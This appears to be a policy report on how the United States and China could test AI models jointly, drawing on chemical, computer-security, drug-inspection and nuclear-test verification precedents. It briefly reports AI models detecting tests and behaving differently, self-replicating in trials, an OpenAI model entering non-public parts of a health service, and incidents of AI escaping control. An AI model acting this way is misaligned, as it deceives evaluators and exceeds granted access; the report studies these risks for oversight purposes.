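CAISI's findings on Chinese models have been mixed. In July 2026, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar in overall ability to an American model from December 2025. None of 31 public attacks hijacked it, and it appeared more robust than other Chinese open-weight models. But it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, and its developer had published no cyber or safeguard results for comparison.

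Chinese criticism has focused on the purpose of such assessments. In September 2026, the Chinese magazine *Wenhua Zongheng* published a translation of a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, with a critical introduction. The editors described the report's "security threats" as material for lobbying the US government to suppress China, and did not mention CAISI's test methods. The report recommended that the Commerce Department publish a national security assessment within 72 hours of a major Chinese release. The British and American institutes spent a week testing Kimi K3 and completed only some of their tests, so a 72-hour deadline would probably produce less reliable results and strengthen the critics' case.

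### Testing a rival's model alone or together

An open-weight model can be tested without anyone's permission. For GLM-5.2, CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, so Z.ai could not watch the test or adjust the model during it. This independence is one reason *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (Remler, 2026) can propose testing as part of an American policy that neither bans Chinese models nor ignores them.

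When one side tests a model alone, its results are less persuasive to the other side. CAISI chose a compressed version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai appeared to serve that version to its own users, and it warned that tests through Z.ai's service might give different results. It also reproduced two of the company's published scores to check its set-up. Despite this care, Chinese readers have to trust CAISI's account of the private tests. American readers have the same problem when Shanghai AI Lab tests American models.

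The Kimi K3 assessment was joint only in the sense that two allies tested a third country's model. It provides little evidence about whether American and Chinese laboratories would agree. To find out, both would have to run the same test and share their methods with each other.

The US and Chinese governments have announced steps more modest than joint testing. Before President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). They had also agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. After the meeting, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed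 that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Exchanging practices would let each side read how the other tests, but they would need to run a test together to learn whether the instructions produce the same result.

Some Chinese experts support more than an exchange of documents. A Tsinghua University scholar quoted in the newsletter aisafetychina considers a sweeping agreement unrealistic but supports technical exchanges on safety evaluation and "joint or parallel" exercises on AI risks. In a parallel test, each laboratory would work in its own country and the laboratories would compare results afterwards, so foreign staff would not need access to government computers.

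### A protocol for a joint test

A first joint test between laboratories that do not trust each other should assess the laboratories as much as the model. The steps below would let them do this without agreeing on a threshold.

1. Choose one hazard that both governments recognize, such as cyberattacks by criminals. State who the attacker is, what they are trying to do and what other tools they have.
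2. Choose an open-weight model. Both laboratories check a digital fingerprint of the file, so that they know they are testing the same version at the same level of compression. A second model from the other country would keep the exercise from looking like a trial of one side's industry.
3. Choose harmless proxy tasks. In cyber, these could be flaws that the software's maker has already fixed, on a network with no route to the internet. In biology, they could be procedures with harmless organisms. Each laboratory supplies half the tasks, and both check the translations.
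4. Fix the elicitation and the grading. The laboratories write down the prompts, tools, computing budget, number of attempts and randomness settings, and decide how to count refusals and partial success.
5. Run the test twice, first with the fixed settings and then with each laboratory's own best methods. The first run shows whether they can reproduce each other's work, and the second shows how much they differ in skill.
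6. Keep the runs blind. Each laboratory deposits a fingerprint of its results before it sees the other's, so neither can adjust its figures to match.
7. Compare the results task by task, then explain the gaps by exchanging transcripts, regrading them and changing one setting at a time.

Several components of a joint test already exist. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* introduces a newer open-weight model that could be a Chinese candidate for testing. ExploitBench uses published vulnerabilities, and CAISI has rebuilt it in Inspect, the British software that Shanghai AI Lab also uses.

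Using identical tasks makes small differences between laboratories easier to detect. Suppose both laboratories run the same 625 tasks with the fixed settings. The model solves 45 tasks only in the first laboratory and 20 only in the second, and the results match on the rest. The gap is 25 tasks, or 4 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.3 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If each laboratory had drawn its own 625 tasks, the standard error of the gap would have been about 2.8 points at scores near 50%, and chance could easily have produced a 4-point difference.

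The last step is to measure how much each difference in method contributes to the gap between the two results. In the opening example, one laboratory reported 46% and the other 58%. Suppose the first repeats its run with the second's computing budget and its score rises to 53%, then adds the second's tools and reaches 56%. It then regrades the second laboratory's transcripts by the first laboratory's rules, and that score falls to 56%. Of the 12-point gap, the budget accounts for 7 points, the tools for 3 and the grading for 2. The budget and tools might have had different effects if added in the other order, so the laboratory should try both orders.

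After this exercise, the governments would know that the 46% and 58% results came from the same model under different conditions, and they could decide which conditions resembled a real attacker's. Even if the two laboratories' results agreed, both could be wrong in the same way if the model detected that it was being tested and behaved differently.

Choosing the laboratories is harder than working out the statistics. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that in both countries the people who know most about testing often lack regulatory or political authority, while those with authority often cannot evaluate frontier models. The technical institutes could run the protocol, but before the test began, each government would have to name an official to receive the result. Otherwise, a successful test might lead to a research paper but no government action.

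### What testers can share safely

Laboratories can compare results without sharing all their information. CAISI already publishes how often models answer its sensitive biology questions, but not the questions themselves. A joint test could extend that practice, with the two sides agreeing in advance who may see each kind of material.

| Material | Who could see it |
|---|---|
| The protocol, the model's fingerprint, settings, scores and standard errors | The public |
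| Proxy tasks and the transcripts they produce | Both laboratories, then the public once nobody needs to reuse the tasks |
| Elicitation methods used in the fixed run | Both laboratories |
| Each side's best private elicitation methods | Only the laboratory that developed them, unless it chooses to share |
| Dangerous biological instructions, attack code for unfixed flaws, intelligence about attackers | Only the side that holds them |

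Elicitation methods are the most awkward to share, because a technique that brings out more of a model's hacking ability in a test can also make the model better at hacking in use. The Carnegie Endowment suggests weighing the gain in safety against the gain in capability. Its example is a technique that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, which the United States would probably want even an adversary to adopt. Carnegie recommends discussing broader approaches to testing if direct technical exchange seems too risky.

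The two sides could even compare secret tests by each running their own on the same five open-weight models and sharing only how the models ranked. Five models can be ranked in 120 ways, so two unrelated tests would rarely produce the same ranking by chance. The models should be close in general ability, because otherwise almost any two tests would rank them the same way. Matching rankings would suggest that the tests measured something similar, although one could still be much harder than the other. To learn whether a score of 50% meant the same thing on both, the laboratories would need to include some of the same tasks in each test.

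## How other fields came to accept each other's tests

Chemical regulators, computer-security agencies and drug inspectors all rely on tests or inspections by their foreign counterparts. Chemical regulators agreed on test methods before they accepted each other's data. American and European drug inspectors kept different rules and built trust by observing audits. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a limit for underground nuclear tests, then argued for more than a decade about whether Soviet tests exceeded it.

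### Chemicals: common methods, separate decisions

A company that wants to sell a new chemical in several countries has to show each government how toxic the chemical is. If every government insisted on its own studies, the company would have to repeat them, using additional animals each time. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, removed much of this duplication with a system called Mutual Acceptance of Data.

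The system depends on two sets of rules. The Test Guidelines describe how to run a particular kind of study, such as one on skin irritation or toxicity to fish. The Principles of Good Laboratory Practice cover how a laboratory plans, records and reports its studies, so that an outsider can reconstruct what happened. According to the OECD, the principles grew out of regulations that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published in 1976. A US-led group of experts from 17 countries and three international organizations adapted those regulations for general use.

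In May 1981 the OECD's governing council decided that if a study in one member country followed both sets of rules, the other members had to accept its data when assessing the chemical. OECD's *Council Acts on Mutual Acceptance of Data* says these decisions legally bind every member that does not abstain, while recommendations carry only moral force. Accepting the data was binding but, as the Government of Canada describes it, the council only recommended that members use the common methods in their own testing, so a country could keep its own methods at home.

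Governments took on the duty to accept each other's test data before they had a common system for checking laboratories. In 1989, the council first required members to monitor laboratories through inspections and audits of individual studies. It also limited the duty to data from countries that had set up such monitoring.

They had not agreed on how to interpret the data either. In December 1982, a year and a half after the decision on acceptance, the council instructed a committee to keep working on harmonizing hazard assessment, according to the OECD.

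An invented example shows why the system could work without that agreement. In a study that follows the guidelines, rats show no harm at a daily dose of 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. One country divides this by 100, to allow for differences between rats and people and among people, and sets a limit of 0.1 milligrams. Another divides by 1,000, to give children extra protection, and sets a limit of 0.01. If people would take in 0.05 milligrams, the first country allows the chemical and the second restricts it, even though both have accepted the same study.

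The duty covers only non-clinical data on health and environmental safety, according to the OECD's *Chemical Safety and Biosafety Progress Report* (2021), so it does not extend to drug trials in people. The OECD updates the guidelines as the science changes. Countries outside the organization have been able to join the system since 1997, and India did so in 2011.

### Computer security: the same criteria, limited recognition

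The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards. They replaced separate American, Canadian and European criteria in the 1990s. The developer writes a "security target", which states what the product protects and against which threats. A licensed laboratory checks the product against that target, and a national body certifies the result. Seven evaluation assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7, indicate how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product.

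A certificate shows only that a product meets its own security target. Two firewall makers can choose different targets and both earn certificates, much as two AI companies can comply with the Seoul commitments under different thresholds. To make certificates comparable, governments and industry write "protection profiles", which set common requirements for a type of product.

Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA), governments accept each other's certificates. The May 2000 version covered levels up to EAL4. *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, from Germany's cybersecurity authority, BSI, describes the narrower version that replaced it in September 2014. That version covers certificates up to EAL2 and those based on a "collaborative" protection profile, which participants develop together.

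Recognition therefore shrank even though the participants still used the same criteria. A thorough evaluation is harder for a foreign government to check because it depends more on the evaluators' skill and on access to confidential designs. The participants wanted evaluations that different laboratories could reproduce at a reasonable cost, and they relied mainly on common profiles to achieve this. A smaller group of European governments with closer ties continued to recognize each other's certificates at higher levels for products such as smart cards.

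Joint work in this field is ongoing. According to Common Criteria's *News and Events* (2025), one technical community was revising the test steps for drive encryption and taking public comments until December that year. Before existing participants accept a new certification body's certificates, their experts observe how it handles real evaluations. A country can also join only to use other countries' certificates, without issuing its own, as Cyprus did in August 2025.

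China has used the same criteria since 2001, when it adopted the international version, ISO/IEC 15408, as its national standard GB/T 18336. But it does not participate in the arrangement. The participating governments have therefore not committed to recognizing a Chinese laboratory's evaluation of a firewall, even if it applies the same requirements as a German laboratory's.

Shared definitions were therefore not enough for mutual recognition. It is unclear from China's absence what else was missing. Beijing may not want foreign experts observing its certification bodies, and other governments may not want to rely on Chinese laboratories to test security products. More precise criteria would not remove either concern.

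### Drug factories: observing the inspectors

The United States and the EU signed a mutual recognition agreement in 1998 with an annex on inspections of drug factories. Both already required good manufacturing practice, which covers matters such as clean equipment, trained staff and reliable records, but each had its own rules. The annex required each side to satisfy itself that the other's inspections would provide enough information to judge whether a factory met the relevant requirements, without requiring the two to adopt identical procedures.

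The annex allowed three years for these assessments. The EU then had 15 member states, each with its own inspectorate, and the FDA had not finished assessing these inspectorates when the period ended in 2001. The agreement remained in place, but it did not lead to general recognition of drug inspections.

Progress resumed after Congress passed a law in 2012 that let the FDA rely on a foreign authority's inspections if it found that authority capable of meeting American requirements. From 2014, FDA staff observed European officials auditing each other's national inspectorates, starting with Sweden's. By March 2017 they had observed more than a dozen audits. These let the FDA see how well an inspectorate did its work, which it could not have learned by comparing rulebooks. European officials also assessed the FDA.

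The two sides amended the annex in 2017. The EU recognized the FDA that summer, and in November the FDA recognized the authorities of eight EU countries. It later added the others, finishing with Slovakia in July 2019. Because the FDA recognized authorities in stages, a factory in France could benefit before the FDA had finished assessing every other country.

The rules still differed. In the EU, a "qualified person" must certify each batch of a medicine before it goes on sale, a role that does not exist in American law. The amended annex even used different terms for the two assessments, with the EU assessing whether the FDA was "equivalent" and the FDA assessing whether European authorities were "capable".

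Recognition covers inspection findings. Each side still decides whether to approve a drug and may inspect a factory itself. The 2017 agreement also left some products for later, including vaccines and medicines made from blood plasma.

The observed audits were probably not the only reason for success. The 2012 law removed a legal obstacle, both sides wanted to free inspectors for factories in other parts of the world, and their rules were already similar. The case is good evidence that recognition does not require identical rules, but weaker evidence that observed audits could make up for very different ones.

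### Nuclear tests: an agreed limit and disputed readings

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the explosive power of the Hiroshima bomb. The two sides agreed on this limit last. Timerbaev (2007), in *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76*, recalls that the delegations were instructed to write the treaty but leave the limit blank for President Nixon and General Secretary Brezhnev to settle at their summit.

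The choice of 150 kilotons was political. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the head of the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger raised the proposal before the Soviets replied, because the defence secretary insisted on at least 150. Seismic stations outside the Soviet Union could have monitored any of the three limits, but 150 kilotons interfered least with the US weapons programme.

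Each country planned to estimate the size, or yield, of the other's explosions from seismic waves. Seismologists first calculate a magnitude from the logarithm of the waves' amplitude. They then convert it into a yield with a formula based on past explosions of known size. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give published formulas for the main American and Soviet test sites, where *m* is the magnitude and *Y* is the yield in kilotons:

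- Nevada: *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ *Y*
- Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan: *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y*

A magnitude of 6.0 corresponds to very different yields under the two formulas. With the Nevada formula, log₁₀ *Y* is (6.0 − 3.92) / 0.81, or about 2.57, so the yield is about 370 kilotons, more than twice the legal limit. With the Semipalatinsk formula, it is (6.0 − 4.45) / 0.75, or about 2.07, so the yield is about 117 kilotons, comfortably below the limit. Any magnitude between about 5.68 and 6.08 would indicate a violation in Nevada but compliance at Semipalatinsk.

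The cause is geological. The Office of Technology Assessment, a research body of the US Congress, explained in 1988 that hot rock deep beneath Nevada absorbs much of an explosion's seismic energy. The cold, solid rock beneath the Soviet site transmits that energy well. American analysts had derived their formula mainly from tests in Nevada, so they overestimated Soviet yields unless they corrected for the difference.

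An 80-kiloton American test in Alaska had revealed the problem in 1965, when the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons. In 1977 the US government adopted a correction of 0.2 magnitude units. *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) argued that the evidence available in 1977 already supported a correction of at least 0.40 for Semipalatinsk. Part of the evidence came from seismic waves that travel along the Earth's surface and are little affected by the hot rock.

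The size of the correction decides whether a reading of 6.0 counts as a violation. Subtracting it from the reading before applying the Nevada formula gives these results:

| Correction | Estimated yield | Under the 150-kiloton limit? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 370 kilotons | No |
| 0.2 | 209 kilotons | No |
| 0.4 | 119 kilotons | Yes |

A scientific panel had recommended the low correction because it wanted to be fairly sure of not underestimating Soviet tests, but this made false alarms more likely. From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations, which van der Vink and Paine attribute to the inadequate correction.

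Random error caused further confusion. American officials described their estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, which meant that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Combining three independent methods with the same accuracy would reduce the factor to about 1.5, but would not remove an error from using the wrong formula for the site.

Even if both countries complied, some readings would probably be above the limit. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that, depending on the method, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests could have central estimates above 150 kilotons. About the same number of American tests also had central estimates above the limit. The two governments had allowed for explosions that turned out larger than planned. Under an understanding quoted in FAS's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, one or two slight, unintended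 breaches a year would not be a violation, although either side could ask for consultations.

### From calibration to the joint experiment

The original treaty already contained a remedy for the biased formula. It required both countries to exchange geological data and the yields of selected tests at each site, so that the other could work out the right formula. This information might have reassured US senators, who withheld their consent partly because they doubted that the United States could measure Soviet tests accurately enough, but the treaty made the exchange conditional on ratification. The two governments finally exchanged the data in June 1988, though the original treaty gave neither side a way to check the yields the other supplied.

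Scientists outside government had started earlier. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations around the Soviet test site. The Soviets also set off chemical explosions of known size for calibration. Khalturin and colleagues list three joint experiments in September 1987, with charges of between 9 and 20 tons. These were tiny compared with a nuclear test, but a station 255 kilometres away clearly recorded a 10-ton explosion.

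The governments' Joint Verification Experiment followed in 1988, with a nuclear explosion in Nevada on 17 August and another in Kazakhstan on 14 September. Each side measured both explosions, according to FAS. The American method, CORRTEX, used an electrical cable in a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable, and the speed at which it shortened indicated the yield.

In Nevada, CORRTEX put the American explosion at about 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit. Distant Soviet seismic stations, using a method that American officials had dismissed as unreliable, put it at 140 kilotons. The State Department declared that the test complied with the treaty. The discrepancy was within the known uncertainty of CORRTEX, but a similar reading from a Soviet test might have served as further evidence of cheating.

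CORRTEX had its own sources of error. Misjudging the distance between the cable and the bomb by one metre could change an estimate near 150 kilotons by about 50 kilotons. Analysts also had to choose which milliseconds of data to use. For an earlier American test of 62 kilotons, one time window gave an average estimate of 110 kilotons and a narrower window gave 60. Analysts knew to prefer the narrower window only because they had experience with similar tests in similar rock.

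New verification rules followed in June 1990, allowing each country to measure the shock wave of the other's tests above 50 kilotons and to send inspectors for tests above 35. The treaty entered into force that December. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test-Ban Treaty* (1990) attributed lower estimates of past Soviet yields to better geological knowledge, new analytical methods and calibration with on-site measurements. The committee could now rule out major Soviet violations, but could not rule out a few slight ones.

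The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation holds that the experiment's success led to ratification, but Van der Vink and Paine think the main obstacle was political, because the Reagan and Bush administrations did not want further limits on testing. On-site measurement suited both administrations because it could not detect secret tests and so could not help police a complete ban. A properly calibrated seismic network would have been about as accurate.

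The timing supports much of this criticism. Researchers had demonstrated the bias by the early 1970s, so scientific uncertainty cannot explain the whole delay. But calibration narrowed a real disagreement, and the experiment showed that each side could bring its instruments to the other's test site without either side exposing its weapon designs. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* treats the experiment as a precedent for AI, and *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) also looks to past cooperation for lessons.

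Each government gained the right to measure the other's explosions with its own equipment and reach its own conclusion. Neither agreed to accept the other's yield figures, so this is a narrow precedent for accepting each other's tests.

### What the sequence suggests

| Field | Shared first | Added by joint work | Accepted from the other side | Still decided alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | Test methods and laboratory practice | Updated methods | Safety data | Whether the risk is acceptable |
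| Computer security | Evaluation criteria | Common profiles, observation of new certification bodies | Certificates up to EAL2 or based on a common profile | Which products to use |
| Drug factories | Similar aims under separate rules | Observed audits | Inspection findings | Whether to approve a drug, and whether to inspect again |
| Nuclear tests | A limit of 150 kilotons | Calibration and side-by-side measurement | The right to measure on site | The yield estimate and the verdict |

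Chemical regulators could accept each other's data without agreeing on a limit because they produced it by a common method. The nuclear powers agreed on a limit but had no trusted way to measure compliance, and both observed the limit for years while arguing about whether it was being kept. On this evidence, governments need a shared measurement method before they need a shared threshold. Drug inspectors accepted each other's inspections without using identical methods, but only after each side had examined how the other worked.

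Four cases cannot establish a rule, especially since all of them ended in some kind of agreement. Other governments may have followed the same steps and failed.

What other fields test also differs from AI models. A chemical's toxicity doesn't change from year to year, so an old study remains useful, but a developer can change a model's abilities by training it further or connecting it to new tools. Drug factories are more like models because they change too, and inspectors return to them periodically. However, a factory behaves differently during an inspection only if its staff do, while a model may recognize a test and change its behavior by itself.

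The older fields also had more mature measurements. A kiloton is a fixed amount of energy, so seismologists could check a formula against an explosion of known yield. AI evaluators have no comparable unit for how much a model helps with a biological attack, and no model whose true uplift is known. They could train a model to have a particular hidden skill and test whether two laboratories both find it, but this would calibrate the laboratories only for skills of that kind.

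Most of the parties also trusted each other to some extent before they began. The chemical and computer-security systems and the agreement on drug factories developed mainly among allies and close trading partners. Only the nuclear case involved strategic rivals, and those rivals relied least on each other's word.

These arrangements took many years to complete, while AI developers replace their leading models within months. The drug inspectors took 21 years to go from the first agreement to recognition of every EU member state, and the nuclear treaty took 16 years to enter into force.

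## Shared definitions first or joint testing first: the choice for the United States and China

In 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold talks on AI and to warn each other about serious incidents. They have not published a plan for what to settle first. Some experts want them to define the dangers first, and some want to begin with joint testing. Others think each country can reduce the risks under its own rules.

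### What the two governments agreed in 2026

The talks go back to the May summit between President Trump and President Xi in Beijing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then spoke of a "protocol" to keep AI models away from non-state actors, according to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026). On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed on a dialogue between governments.

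The first exchange took place in September, during trade talks in New York. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it, according to a Chinese commerce ministry statement carried by Wallstreetcn. Xi then visited Washington, and both governments announced a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The White House called the forum the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and expected the next exchange "by November". The Chinese government called it the "AI Dialogue" and expected the next exchange "in November".

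Bessent expected the November meeting in Shenzhen to include an exchange of testing practices, but China's public summary did not list testing among the topics (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

The leaders met on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that both favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Xinhua's Chinese-language report has one sentence on the subject, in which Xi called for closer coordination to prevent AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, and does not mention testing or the incident channel.

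By early December, neither government appeared to have announced a separate November round of the dialogue or published a testing method received from the other. The meeting's most specific result was the understanding that humans should take part in military decisions. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### The case for definitions first

The military understanding shows why some experts want definitions first. Describing the understanding in one interview, quoted by AsiaOne, Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". A ship's defence system that shoots down a missile without waiting for an officer would break the first version but probably not the second, so either government could deploy such a system and claim to be keeping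 its word.

The Beijing summit had produced a similar ambiguity. Liu compared the two governments' accounts in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* and found that both claimed stability but meant different things by it.

Several experts want firmer limits. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst quoted by MacCarthy and Schonander, suggests that the two governments define red lines for AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, military escalation, model theft and use by third parties. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would put some constraints on AI development in China and modest ones on American capabilities.

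Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the most far-reaching proposal. Under their agreement, led by the United States and China, verified limits on the scale of training, set in FLOP, would halt dangerous advances. The two countries would have to agree on the limits at the start, because neither would stop training at a limit the other had not accepted.

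A shared line is of limited use without a test, however. In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, agreed on red lines at a meeting in Beijing of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Under their statement, no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- unduly increase its own power and influence
- substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction
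- carry out cyberattacks autonomously that cause serious financial loss
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines

The scientists gave no scores or test procedures, and called for researchers to develop ways of applying the red lines. That December, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two open-weight models had already crossed the self-replication line, making working copies of themselves in 50% and 90% of trials. Shanghai AI Lab's 2025 evaluation also tested self-replication but found no model over a red line. The Fudan team counted a successful copy as a crossing, whereas the lab defines its red lines as harmful outcomes in the world. Two governments could interpret "red line" as differently as these two Shanghai teams did.

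### Turning a goal into a checkable claim

One remedy is to rewrite each goal as a statement that an outsider could check. Shih and colleagues, a group of Chinese and Western researchers, examine how governance goals can become "concrete, checkable claims" and discuss three complementary ways to verify them, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. The Safe AI Forum, the organization behind IDAIS, published their paper on 24 November 2026.

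For example, nobody can check the goal "Keep models that help amateurs make biological weapons away from the public" as written. A hypothetical checkable version might read: "Before release, laboratory L ran the agreed biology test on the model with fingerprint F, with its refusals removed, and the model scored below 30%." This claim would be false if the laboratory never ran the test, tested a different file, left the refusals on or recorded a score of 30% or higher.

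Each possibility requires different evidence. Inspectors could read the test records and repeat a sample of the tasks. A cryptographic proof could show that the score came from the stated model file without revealing its weights. Infrastructure such as monitoring equipment in a data centre could show whether the developer trained the model further after the test. War on the Rocks describes two such tools: logs of data-centre use, and hardware that can attest to its own use without disclosing training details.

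The two governments could verify the example without agreeing that 30% was the right limit, as long as they agreed on the test, the file and the settings. Shih and colleagues caution that some of the mechanisms are more mature than others and that workable arrangements will need more research and testing.

### The case for testing first

Advocates of testing first expect definitions to stay vague until testers discover where they disagree. A hacking test might have ten settings, such as the number of attempts or the tools allowed, with two reasonable options for each. Negotiators could then specify the test in 1,024 ways (2¹⁰), with little basis for choosing among them. If two laboratories changed one setting at a time, they might find that three settings explained most of the difference in their scores, and negotiators could focus the definition on those three.

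What governments can measure also affects what they are willing to define. According to War on the Rocks, the first nuclear test-ban treaty, signed in 1963, left out underground tests, the category that required intrusive verification. American and Chinese negotiators might leave out the most dangerous AI abilities for the same reason if they wrote limits before their countries' laboratories had tried to measure anything together.

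The World Internet Conference report proposes joint evaluations first and recognition of results later. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend a more cautious version, in which specialists exchange testing protocols and ways to reduce risk. Their initial list covers cyberattacks, biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and errors that could cause catastrophic damage to critical infrastructure. They would postpone red lines and limits on release until the two sides had built some trust.

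Joint tests would expose disagreements that an exchange of documents would miss. They still require some shared definitions, because testers must agree on who the attacker is before they can choose the tasks. In practice, if the two countries test first, they would still have to define the measurement, but could leave the threshold for later.

The greater danger is that joint testing never produces a threshold. The international network's three joint exercises did not, and the Seoul ministers' plan apparently didn't either. Testing is more likely to produce one if the governments set a deadline for officials to propose a threshold based on the results.

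### The case for acting in parallel

Some experts think the two countries can make progress without common rules. Sheehan (2026), of the Carnegie Endowment, calls this "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*. Each country would reduce the risks of its own systems for its own security, whatever the other does. Sheehan points out that even leading scientists don't know how to keep more powerful AI safe. It is therefore more important for both countries to get better at building AI safely than for them to do the same things.

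In a China Daily article summarized by ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, ITIF's Daniel Castro argued that the United States and China can conduct joint research, report incidents and carry out red-team tests without shared laws or aligned regulations.

A practical advantage of parallel action is that neither side depends on promises it cannot verify. MacCarthy and Schonander cite the 2024 statement in which Presidents Biden and Xi both affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each country already had its own reasons for the policy, so the two negotiated only when and how to announce it.

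National interest is a weaker guide when much of the harm would fall abroad. Suppose a safeguard for an open-weight model costs $30 million and prevents $200 million of expected damage worldwide, $20 million of it in the developer's own country. The safeguard is worthwhile for the world, but a government that counted only domestic losses would not require it. Parallel action therefore works best for dangers that threaten both countries at home, such as an engineered pandemic.

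Sheehan sees talks as a way to learn whether the other side understands a risk and has worked on it seriously, without having to trust its intentions. Such talks can ease the fear that the other country is ignoring safety, but a regulator cannot learn from them whether a particular model is safe. Sheehan accepts that the approach might not be enough.

### Who would do the defining and testing?

Asia Society argues that both countries first need institutions that can define risk thresholds, evaluate models and speak with enough authority to sustain an agreement. In its view, any progress requires combining technical evaluation, national security, industrial policy, diplomacy and political authorization, which neither government has done.

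The American side is far from this. CAISI has more experience testing frontier models than any other part of the US government, but it can't decide whether a company may release one. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head after four days because of the appointee's previous job at Anthropic. In June, administration officials reportedly told the center to pause publishing its evaluations, although it published new ones in July. The Energy Department has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since 2024, so some of the relevant expertise is outside CAISI.

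An earlier dialogue, in Geneva in May 2024, failed partly because of who attended. MacCarthy and Schonander write that the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and that the discussion drifted to politics and trade. Asia Society instead blames the reliance on generalist diplomats and White House staff, and the absence of institutions with both technical capacity and authority over frontier models. On either account, the new talks need both people who can run tests and people who can make commitments.

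This is a strong argument against accepting verdicts soon, because neither side yet has an institution that could reliably deliver one. It is a weaker argument for delaying tests, because laboratories in both countries can already run them and Asia Society itself hopes the dialogue will push both governments to build the missing institutions.

### Which incident triggers an alert?

The incident channel needs a shared definition of a reportable incident now, whatever the governments decide about testing. An official who discovers a problem has to know whether to call. EconoTimes found no public rule on which incidents count, who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

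According to Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, the main unsettled question is who has the right to define the trigger. The commentary reports that China wants the two sides to be equals and wants neither to decide alone what counts as a serious threat.

The commentary also recounts a CNN report of a near miss in spring 2026. An American military analyst used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship, and the chatbot wrongly indicated that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons components to Iran. US forces were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst spotted the error. The Pentagon declined to comment.

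The table applies three possible triggers to that case, to an incident that OpenAI disclosed and to an invented attack.

| Event | An AI system acts outside its operator's control | Serious harm has occurred | The other country could suffer harm or see a hostile act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot's error nearly leads US forces to board a Chinese ship | No | No | Yes |
| An OpenAI model enters non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service | Yes | No, on OpenAI's account | No |
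| Criminals use a Chinese open-weight model to shut down American hospitals | No | Yes | Yes |

Only the last trigger covers both cases that directly concern the two countries. It could also require an alert before any damage occurred. In the Australian case, Australia would still need a warning through a different channel.

A broad trigger for reporting incidents to the other country would produce too many alerts. Huxiu cites a count by CLTR, a British organization, of 306 incidents in July 2026 in which AI systems escaped control, or about ten a day. If three of them mattered to the other country and officials reported all 306, about 1% of the alerts would be useful. A narrower rule that produced six alerts, including two of the three that mattered, would be far easier to act on but would miss the third. The two governments have to decide together how to balance missed incidents against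 false alarms, because one side's false alarms take up the other side's time.

They also need to agree on what technology the channel covers. The White House announcement refers to "SI incidents" and the Chinese one to "AI incidents". The Trump administration generally uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, but an official could read it as covering only the most advanced systems and decide that an ordinary chatbot's mistake about a ship did not qualify. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. They should therefore specify which line to use when an AI error affects a military operation.

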